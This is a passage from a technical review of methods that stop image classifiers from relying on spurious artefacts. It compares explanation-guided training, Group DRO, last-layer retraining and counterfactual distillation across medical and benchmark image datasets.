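The uncorrected pneumonia network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one only 20% of the time (an AUC of 0.20), because it followed the view. Activation matching raised this to 68%, close to the 76% that an ordinary network reached on data without the correlation, but its maps overlapped the boxes slightly less than the uncorrected network's did. GradMask produced the best maps for pneumonia but reached only 49%, no better than guessing. The rise from 20% still means that the network followed the view much less.

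On the heart task, two methods improved both the maps and the AUC, but background shuffling had the highest AUC with slightly worse maps. These differences in AUC are small compared with the variation between runs. The results for Ross and colleagues' penalty are weak evidence about how well it works, because the smallest permitted penalty weight was selected in the search for settings on both tasks.

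Maps and accuracy did improve together on a synthetic task. The network had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two, and a square in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct class. The test set swapped the corners, and the uncorrected network got an AUC of 0. The masks covered only the crosses, and the square always lay outside them. But a hospital's equipment or a change of view can affect the whole X-ray, including the part inside the mask.

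On data without the correlation, where there was nothing to correct, activation matching also lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. Allowing far smaller penalty weights restored AUC for hearts but not for pneumonia.

The gains also depended on how the researchers chose the settings. They had used validation images with the reversed correlation, which a developer may not have. When they repeated the experiment with validation images that matched the training set and fixed the penalty weights at 1, no method got above 0.43 on pneumonia, compared with 0.37 for the uncorrected network. On hearts, background shuffling still reached 0.78, compared with 0.64 without correction.

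### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Overlap with a mask measures a map's plausibility. If the map is not faithful to the network, moving it onto the right region may not affect accuracy. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) tested this idea on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. The model receives the picture as a list of detected objects, and the masks mark the objects that matter for the question.

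They combined four training objectives, two that use the mask to alter the input and two that use it to constrain the attribution map. The table describes each one and gives results on computer-generated scenes. The shifted test set has a different mix of question types from the training set. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's attribution map and the mask, with a maximum of 1.

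| Objective | What it adds to training | Accuracy, shifted test set | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Sufficiency | Classify the picture correctly from the important objects alone | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | Give every answer equal probability when the important objects are missing | 38.3% | 0.09 |
| Invariance | Penalise attribution outside the mask | 38.9% | 0.29 |
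| Alignment | Reward similarity between the map and the mask | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| All four | – | 43.8% | 0.23 |

The combined method was the most accurate even though its maps were less plausible than those of the model without guidance. The content of the masks mattered, because random masks reduced the combined method's accuracy to 33.3%. Earlier researchers had found that guidance with random masks improved accuracy as much as guidance with real ones.

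Ying and colleagues examined four million individual predictions. They measured fidelity by keeping or removing the objects that a map ranked highest and recording how much the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful maps, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a plausible map is a good sign only if it is also faithful.

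They also tried to predict accuracy on the shifted test set from tests of behaviour on ordinary data, such as whether the model could still answer when it saw only the important objects. Accuracy on ordinary data already had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted set, and adding the behavioural tests did not improve the prediction. However, the shift was in the questions, not the images, so these tests may be more useful for predicting what happens when an image artefact changes.

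### The four objectives on known artefacts

Dembinsky and colleagues applied the same four objectives to image classifiers with known artefacts. They pasted small pictures of clothing, in ten classes, onto photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. The network had to name the garment. Depending on the dataset, the artefact was a coloured square in the upper left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They also made a version without an artefact.

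Each dataset had 20,000 training images. The researchers trained an 18-layer convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested both networks on images with the same correlation as the training set and on a shifted set in which the artefact was random. Without guidance, a stronger correlation raised accuracy on the ordinary test images and lowered it on the shifted ones, so the networks were using the artefacts.

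Sufficiency was the most effective objective, raising accuracy on the shifted images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average. Almost all the useful gains came with strong correlations, since a network that hardly uses an artefact has little to correct. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when they were combined, and the combination often lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. The researchers had not tuned the four weights jointly, so a better combination may exist. The transformer showed the same pattern, with less room for improvement.

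A linear model would give the opposite ranking. In the earlier example f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, ordinary training uses only the artefact x₂. Sufficiency keeps the original images and adds copies with x₂ = 0. With equal weight on both, minimising the squared error gives w₁ = 1/3 and w₂ = 2/3, whereas a gradient penalty of the same weight lowers w₂ to 1/3. Giving the copies more weight never brings w₂ below 1/2, because the artefact still predicts the label in the originals.

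In a real network, however, the gradient on a fully visible square can be close to zero even if the output depends on the square's presence, as the earlier curve showed. Invariance and alignment can then change the map while leaving most of the reliance in place. Sufficiency requires the network to classify the garment correctly when the square is absent, and it does not depend on gradients with respect to the pixels.

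Another possible reason is that the penalties were too weak. The invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, whereas Ross and colleagues had recommended making the two about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues respond that even small penalty weights changed the maps, and that larger ones had little further effect. But penalties strong enough to change the maps may still have been too weak to change what the network uses.

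### Testing the garment and the artefact separately

Accuracy on shifted images can improve for reasons other than reduced reliance. The researchers therefore also showed the networks two kinds of partial image. One kept the garment on a plain background of average colour, and the other kept only the artefact. They defined a network's preference for the object as

Φ = A_object − A_artefact,

where each A is accuracy on one kind of partial image. In the artefact-only images, the artefact always matched the class. If a network gets 50% of the garments right and 90% of the artefacts, Φ is −40 points.

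Without guidance, the convolutional network did better on the coloured square than on the garment at every correlation strength. For backgrounds and colour casts, it mostly used the garment when the correlation was 50% and relied increasingly on the artefact as the correlation grew. Sufficiency shifted the network towards the garment most reliably, mainly for squares and for strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the artefact alone, but often lowered accuracy on the garment as well.

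These partial images give sufficiency an advantage, because its training images also show a garment on a plain background of average colour. Part of its higher accuracy on garment-only images may come from familiarity with the format. The shifted test images avoid this problem because they are complete pictures, and sufficiency also did best on them when the artefact was a square or a strongly correlated background.

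Colour casts were harder to correct because a tint also covers the garment's pixels. The cut-out garment therefore still pairs the tint with its usual label, and training on it can even strengthen that link. Penalising attribution outside the garment does not help much either, because the network can use the tint inside the mask. Invariance and alignment performed closer to sufficiency here, mainly because sufficiency did worse.

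### Why fidelity can fall as maps improve

Dembinsky and colleagues computed maps with six methods. Plausibility improved most for input gradients, which the guidance had used, and for two closely related methods. It improved less, and less consistently, for LIME, the related method SHAP, and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the class score changes. Occlusion is the closest of the six to a direct test of reliance, so its smaller improvement suggests that the gradients changed more than the behaviour did.

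To measure fidelity, the researchers deleted pixels in steps, replacing them with an average value. In one run they began with the pixels that the map ranked highest, and in another with those it ranked lowest. Let M_i be 1 if the prediction is still the same after i steps of the first run and 0 if it has changed, and let L_i be the same for the second run. The fidelity score is

DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³,

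where n is the number of steps. The cubed factor gives the most weight to the early steps. A faithful map should make the prediction change quickly when deletion starts at the top and slowly when it starts at the bottom.

Fidelity did not improve along with accuracy or plausibility. When backgrounds matched the class in 95% of images, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy on the shifted images and preference for the garment, but the convolutional network's fidelity score fell for all six kinds of map. When squares matched the class equally often, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, object preference and plausibility, but fidelity still fell.

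The researchers attribute this to the map changing more than the network's behaviour. Before correction, a map that highlights the square is faithful because the network uses the square. After correction, the map may lie almost entirely on the garment while the network still responds somewhat to the square. Deleting from the bottom of the ranking then removes the square early, which can change the prediction.

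A fidelity score can also fall when the map is perfectly accurate. Suppose pixels are deleted in four steps and the network relies on a small square. Deleting the highest-ranked quarter of the pixels changes the prediction at once, while deleting from the bottom changes it only at the last step. The score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.125, or about 1.55. If a corrected network uses the whole garment, it may still recognise what remains after the first quarter is gone. The prediction then changes at the second step, and the score drops to about 0.55 because the evidence is more spread out. Fidelity therefore does not measure whether a network uses the right evidence, and an uncorrected network can score very highly on it.

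### How far the result carries

According to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues chose each penalty weight by its accuracy on the shifted test set, though an appendix refers to the validation set. Picking the best of five weights on the test data favours every correction over the uncorrected network, so the gain of 4.8 points may be too high. The small gains from invariance and alignment are more informative, because these objectives had the same advantage. When the researchers chose the weights for plausibility instead, invariance and alignment still improved the maps most.

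The images are synthetic, with exact masks and one artefact at a time, so the results may not apply to natural artefacts. They also don't show that constraining an explanation never works. Alignment alone raised accuracy by 4.8 points in Ying and colleagues' tests, perhaps because their models used a short list of objects instead of thousands of pixels. Schramowski and colleagues' penalty clearly reduced a network's reliance on the agar around plant leaves.

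Dembinsky and colleagues also cite work on locating crack tips in which the target maps came from the physical stress field around the crack. They think attribution constraints can be useful when the target has a causal basis like this, and object mainly to treating any mask that looks reasonable to a person as the correct explanation. Sufficiency uses the same masks as invariance and alignment, so even a good mask may be more useful for altering the images than as a target for the map. More generally, people can change a model's attribution maps without a matching change in its predictions.

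### When the artefact's influence has already spread

An explanation can also point to the right place while the artefact affects the output from elsewhere in the network. Wang and Lu studied this on Waterbirds and UrbanCars by replacing activations at the artefact's location, layer by layer. UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures in which both the background and an extra object are correlated with the type of car.

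They measured how much of the artefact's effect each replacement removed:

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the artefact).

If the score for "waterbird" is 8 with water in the background and 4 without it, and replacement lowers it from 8 to 5, then replacement has removed three of the four points the water added, so W is 0.75. Wang and Lu consider the influence locked in once W stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. This happened in 86% to 93% of the tested cases, typically about 60% of the way through the network. Replacing a larger area delayed the lock-in but did not prevent it.

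The rates apply only to pictures in which the artefact clearly affected the prediction, since the researchers had discarded the rest. The original picture still contained the background, so the network was not responding to an artefact missing from its input. The background's influence had reached the bird's positions by the later layers, so a late-layer heat map centred on the bird could hide a strong influence from the water.

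Making the artefact undetectable inside the network did not fully solve the problem either. Wang and Lu applied LEACE, a method that edits activations so that a linear classifier can no longer identify a chosen concept. Before the edit, such a classifier identified the artefact with 92.4% accuracy from the network's late activations. Afterwards it scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing. To see what was left of the artefact's effect, the researchers calculated the residual

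R = JS(corrected, artefact-free) / JS(original, artefact-free),

where JS measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. The edit left an average residual of 0.28, so the predictions were still more than a quarter as far from the artefact-free ones as before. Some of that distance could be damage from the edit rather than influence from the artefact. Still, the result resembles Pahde and colleagues' vision transformer, whose measured slope along the CAV fell to zero while the artefacts went on causing most of the same errors.

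Wang and Lu's own method, Evidence Reset, trains a small network to choose a layer where the artefact's influence is not yet fixed and to rebuild the activations there as if the artefact were absent. It lowered the residual to 0.16 and raised worst-group accuracy from 61.8% to 85.6%, averaged over both datasets and two architectures. It needs a mask of the artefact for every image it corrects, including those the model classifies after deployment.

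The residual also stayed high after training that improves accuracy without using explanations. GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 91.0%, but the reported residual fell only from 0.89 to 0.64. These residuals need caution because an uncorrected network should have a residual of 1 by definition, and Wang and Lu do not explain how they obtained 0.89 or which predictions they compared for a retrained network.

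Removing one artefact sometimes increased the influence of another. Correcting only the background or only the extra object in UrbanCars raised the residual for the other artefact by more than 0.05 in 11.8% of cases. The average increase was small, but a heat map or accuracy test aimed at the corrected artefact would not detect such an increase.

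## Side-by-side comparisons with methods that use no explanations

Finding an artefact with explanations and then correcting for it takes many steps, so it matters whether simpler methods work as well. Direct comparisons are scarce, which the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes to researchers who work in isolation, use different terms and make different assumptions about what is known about the artefact. The two best-established alternatives are Group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which appeared in the results for counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). Both need group labels that record which images contain the artefact. They use these labels to change how much each group counts in training, without examining which image features the model uses.

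### Training on the group with the highest loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a group with 10 images out of 1,000 hardly affects it. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

minimise max_g L_g,

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted this idea to large neural networks. Training only on the current worst group is unstable, so their algorithm gives every group a weight q_g and raises the weights of groups with a high loss. In simplified form, the update is

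q_g ← q_g · exp(ηL_g),

after which the algorithm rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose four groups start with equal weights of 0.25, three have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2. With a large step size of η = 1, one update raises the fourth group's weight to 0.69.

Group DRO fails when a network memorises its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and no group is clearly the worst. This happened with the celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the artefact is gender. Ordinary training and Group DRO both fitted the training images almost perfectly, and both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on the test images.

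Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by stopping training early or by making weight decay at least a thousand times stronger than usual. With strong weight decay, Group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group. Ordinary training with strong weight decay reached only 37.8%, because a network that cannot fit every image lowers its average loss most by fitting the large groups at the expense of the small ones.

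They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is an adjustable setting. This favours small groups, on which networks usually generalise worse. On Waterbirds, the added term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Drawing images from every group equally often, a simpler method than Group DRO, achieved most of Group DRO's gain over ordinary training. After a wider search for settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 88.9% on the celebrity photographs. Equal sampling reached 88.0% and 83.3%, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for ordinary training.

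### Retraining only the last layer

DFR applies the same balancing to a single layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network in the ordinary way on all the images. They then replace its last layer and train only the new one, using a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. This amounts to logistic regression on the fixed layers' features. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights removes many features entirely. They train the last layer on ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

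A new last layer can recombine existing features but can't create new ones. If it raises worst-group accuracy, the earlier layers must already have computed the useful features, and the old last layer must have given too much weight to the artefact.

Another test on Waterbirds supports this. An ordinary network trained on images in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the label had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. A network trained on images whose backgrounds always matched the label improved from 38.4% to 94%. Both came close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained only on birds against grey. The networks could recognise the birds, but a conflicting background often led them to the wrong label.

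The researchers also revisited Shah and colleagues' experiment with pictures that joined a digit to a car or truck, in which networks used the easy digits and ignored the vehicles. When the digits matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was again 0%. But when 1% or 5% of the images were exceptions, a network given a new last layer could identify the vehicles almost as well as one trained on vehicles alone. Even a few exceptions were enough for the network to learn useful features, though it did not rely much on those features.

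These features can also come from earlier training on other images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% accuracy in the worst group with a new last layer. Networks trained on Waterbirds from random starting weights reached only 53.9% after DFR. On the much larger set of celebrity photographs, with 162,770 training images, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining. DFR therefore seems to need either pretraining or a lot of data.

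DFR can also leave much of the reliance in place. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when a picture's texture and shape conflict. An ordinary network classified 21.4% of such pictures by shape. Retraining its last layer on pictures without the usual textures raised the share to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested DFR on medical data and similarly concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

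### Results with many labelled images

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with published results for other methods that do not use explanations. All the methods except ordinary training used group labels to choose their settings, and most also used the labels in training. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs the labels only for choosing settings, because it treats the images that a first model misclassifies as likely members of the rare groups and gives them more weight. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. The average weights each group by its share of the training images, so the large groups dominate it.

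| Method | Waterbirds | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 |
| JTT | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 |
| Training on a balanced subset | 89.1 / – | 85.6 / – |
| Group DRO | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 |

With this many labelled images, methods that use no explanations already set a high standard. Wu and colleagues' explanation-based method, DISC, reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, equal sampling reached 88.0% from the same starting accuracy. The two studies differ in other ways, but DISC also gave extra weight to the small groups, so the explanations may have added little.

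Results on other collections are less favourable to all of these methods. Delzer and Bender cite independent benchmarks with mixed results, including some in which ordinary training matched or beat the leading corrections. As far as Delzer and Bender know, none of those benchmarks includes CFKD or the gradient penalty along a CAV.

### Results with eight images in each rare group

Delzer and Bender tested both these methods, along with projection, DFR and Group DRO. They used the five kinds of image described earlier: squares, smiles, blond hair, tumour tissue and follicles. Each kind except the follicles came in two versions of 1,000 images. The artefact was strongly linked to both classes in one version, and in the second it was strongly linked to only one class and appeared in half of the other class's images. A rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle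 collection was larger, with 1,507 images and at least 93 training images in every group.

For each of these nine settings, the researchers trained one 18-layer network from random weights and applied every correction to it. They also fine-tuned the later layers after projecting, which most earlier tests of projection did not do. The table shows the results with correct group labels. Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The words in brackets show how many classes had a strong link to the artefact.

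| Images | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty along the CAV | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (both) | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares (one) | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiles (both) | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
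| Smiles (one) | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair (both) | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond hair (one) | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Tumour tissue (both) | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
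| Tumour tissue (one) | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings, the penalty along the CAV in two, and DFR in one. Averaged over all nine, CFKD gained 19.4 points over the uncorrected network, the penalty 14.3, projection 10.6, Group DRO 6.6 and DFR 4.2.

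Most of this lead comes from the squares and the faces. In the three medical settings, the average gains were much closer, from 8.2 points for DFR to 11.6 for CFKD. The order there also changes for worst-group accuracy, which averaged 65.4% for Group DRO, 64.9% for projection, 63.4% for the penalty, 51.4% for DFR and 49.6% for CFKD. Three settings are too few for a reliable ranking, but these results give no clear reason to prefer methods that use explanations for medical images.

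The second tissue setting is the clearest evidence against the two leading methods. DFR, Group DRO and projection each raised average group accuracy by about 6 points, while CFKD left it unchanged and the penalty lowered it slightly. Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed. Its counterfactuals looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the altered tissue was realistic or which label it should have.

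### Accuracy in the common groups

A correction may help a rare group at the expense of the common ones. Delzer and Bender do not list the accuracy of every group, but the averages give an indication. With an average group accuracy A and a worst-group accuracy W, the other three groups have a mean accuracy of

(4A − W) / 3.

When only one class is strongly linked to the artefact, one group is rare and three are common. The formula gives the mean accuracy of the common groups if the rare group has the lowest accuracy, but overstates that mean if a common group does. The table gives the result in per cent.

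| Images (one class strongly linked) | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty along the CAV | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 86.8 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 92.6 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| Smiles | 78.9 | 77.1 | 71.1 | 82.7 | 85.5 | 87.3 |
| Blond hair | 88.1 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 93.6 |
| Tumour tissue | 86.5 | 88.9 | 82.8 | 86.9 | 81.8 | 88.5 |

Group DRO lowered accuracy in the common groups in three of the four settings, with the largest drop for smiles. The penalty lowered it by about 5 points for blond hair and tumour tissue. For blond hair, accuracy in the worst group also rose by 25.5 points, so the drop in the common groups may simply reflect the loss of a helpful artefact.

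On the squares, the penalty and CFKD raised accuracy in the common groups by more than 9 points. These images depend on only two brightness values, so Delzer and Bender could plot each network's decisions directly. Group DRO lowered the network's confidence on the common groups. Projection and the penalty corrected many errors on the rare groups without lowering that confidence.

### Corrections with imperfect labels

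A developer without group labels may have to obtain them with SpRAy, whose labels were often wrong. Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with SpRAy's labels in the five settings where they were usable. CFKD needs no group labels, so its results do not change. Each cell in the table gives average group accuracy in per cent, first with correct labels and then with SpRAy's.

| Images | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty along the CAV |
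|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (both) | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares (one) | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiles (both) | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Tumour tissue (one) | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

The penalty had the two largest drops, 11.7 points on smiles and 11.0 on follicles. On follicles, a developer following this procedure would have ended up with a worse classifier than the uncorrected network. Its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 72.5% before correction, and its worst-group accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 48.1%.

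The results for squares also indicate how much chance affects this study. SpRAy's labels there were almost perfect, yet the penalty gained 7 points in one setting and projection lost 9 in the other. If changes this large can occur with nearly identical labels, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The best explanation-based method beat the better of DFR and Group DRO by more than 9 points in five of the nine settings, all of them squares or faces.

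### Choosing settings without enough exceptions

Delzer and Bender attribute much of this variation to the choice of settings. Every correction has settings, such as the layer, the strength of a penalty or the number of training rounds. Using the artefact raises a model's ordinary validation accuracy, so a developer needs validation images in which the artefact and the label disagree to choose these settings. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that some additional information of this kind is always needed, because two accounts of how the images arose can predict exactly the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable.

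Kirichenko and colleagues note that almost all methods in this field use group-labelled images to choose their settings, even those that don't need group labels for training. They argue that anyone who has such images should also train on them, as DFR does.

With two validation images per rare group, luck can easily decide which setting a developer chooses. A model that is right half the time in both rare groups has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four rare validation images correctly. If a developer tries 20 settings that each produce such a model, and the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least one classifies all four correctly is about 72%. Real settings produce related models, so their errors are not independent, but trying many settings still makes it more likely that the developer will choose a model that was just lucky.

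Several of Delzer and Bender's results show the effect:

- For blond hair with one strongly linked class, projection worked best on the test images at the sixth layer, but validation accuracy was highest at the first.
- On follicles, validation accuracy favoured a classifier CAV, which gave projection 76.6% on the test images. A pattern CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%.
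- For smiles with SpRAy's labels, the chosen version of the penalty reached 57.0%. Another of the 20 best candidates would have done about as well as the version trained with correct labels, which reached 68.7%. The labels were good enough for correcting the network, but not for choosing the best correction.

The penalty is especially vulnerable because it has many settings. The researchers tried strengths from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes could greatly alter the result. Settings that worked for one version of a dataset could fail for the other. They tuned only the weight decay strength for Group DRO, which may explain its steadier results. For CFKD, they based selection on feedback accuracy instead of group labels, so it depended on the teacher.

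### How fair the comparison was

The study is described as a reproducibility study, but Bender helped develop CFKD. It also repeats many figures from the 2025 paper on CFKD, so it is not a second confirmation. The DFR results do differ. Bender and colleagues reported 73.3% for DFR on follicles, well behind Group DRO and the penalty. In the later paper, DFR reached 82.7%, second only to CFKD. On tumour tissue, DFR fell from 71.9% to 63.2%.

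CFKD also had the advantage of a teacher trained on unbiased images. But the researchers gave DFR no extra images because they considered that an unfair advantage, so DFR had to reuse training images. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images that the network has not seen. In their tests on the celebrity photographs, reusing training images lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 80.7%.

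The harm was probably greater here. In most settings, DFR had only 32 images, eight from each group, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly. The loss was therefore close to zero, and fine-tuning hardly changed the last layer. The original method would avoid this problem because it discards the old last layer and trains a new one, but 32 images are still very few for choosing weights for 512 features. DFR worked much better on follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly.

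Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage because it started from a network that had already memorised the rare images, whereas developers normally use it for the main training.

The random starting weights put DFR at a further disadvantage, since its best results on Waterbirds depended on pretraining. Bender and colleagues compared DFR with CFKD on tumour tissue using UNI, the model pretrained on tissue images. CFKD led DFR by 6.8 points with the network trained from scratch, but by only 2.3 points when they fine-tuned UNI and 1.6 when they kept its layers fixed. A hospital would probably start from a pretrained model, so the smaller differences may be closer to what it would see.

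The comparison is still relevant despite these objections, because developers often have few exceptions and cannot easily collect more. DFR and Group DRO then have few examples to learn from, while CFKD can create exceptions if someone can judge them. Projection and the penalty received the same group labels as DFR and Group DRO and had no teacher. Their lead on squares and smiles is therefore better evidence that explanations helped, though their wider search for settings makes this less certain.

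### When there is more than one artefact

Each dataset in this comparison had one labelled artefact. Real collections usually have several, which is a practical problem for methods that balance groups. With two classes and k artefacts, each present or absent, there are 2^(k+1) groups. The seven artefacts that Bissoto and colleagues labelled in skin images would give 256 groups, many of them probably empty.

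Correcting for only some of the artefacts can also increase reliance on the rest, as Li and colleagues documented in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). *Peel, Don't Whack* attributes the effect to partial coverage, since any set of corrections deals with only some of the shortcuts in real data.

The linear model from earlier shows how this can happen. The object feature x₁ equals the label plus noise of variance 1, and the artefact x₂ equals the label exactly. If we add a second artefact, x₃, which equals the label plus noise of variance 0.25, ordinary training still uses only x₂. If a correction then blocks x₂ completely, the weights that minimise the squared error are 1/6 for the object and 2/3 for x₃, so the model now relies mainly on an artefact it did not use before. The correction has to block both artefacts for the model to rely only on the object.

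Correcting a model for one shortcut can make it rely more on another, whether or not the correction uses explanations. Group accuracies based on x₂ alone might not reveal this. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises standard tests for checking whether a model avoids a known shortcut but not whether it now uses features that define the task. In Delzer and Bender's tissue images, for example, a network corrected for the hospital's colour cast could have come to rely more on the black bars that appeared only in healthy samples, and the reported accuracies would not show whether it had.
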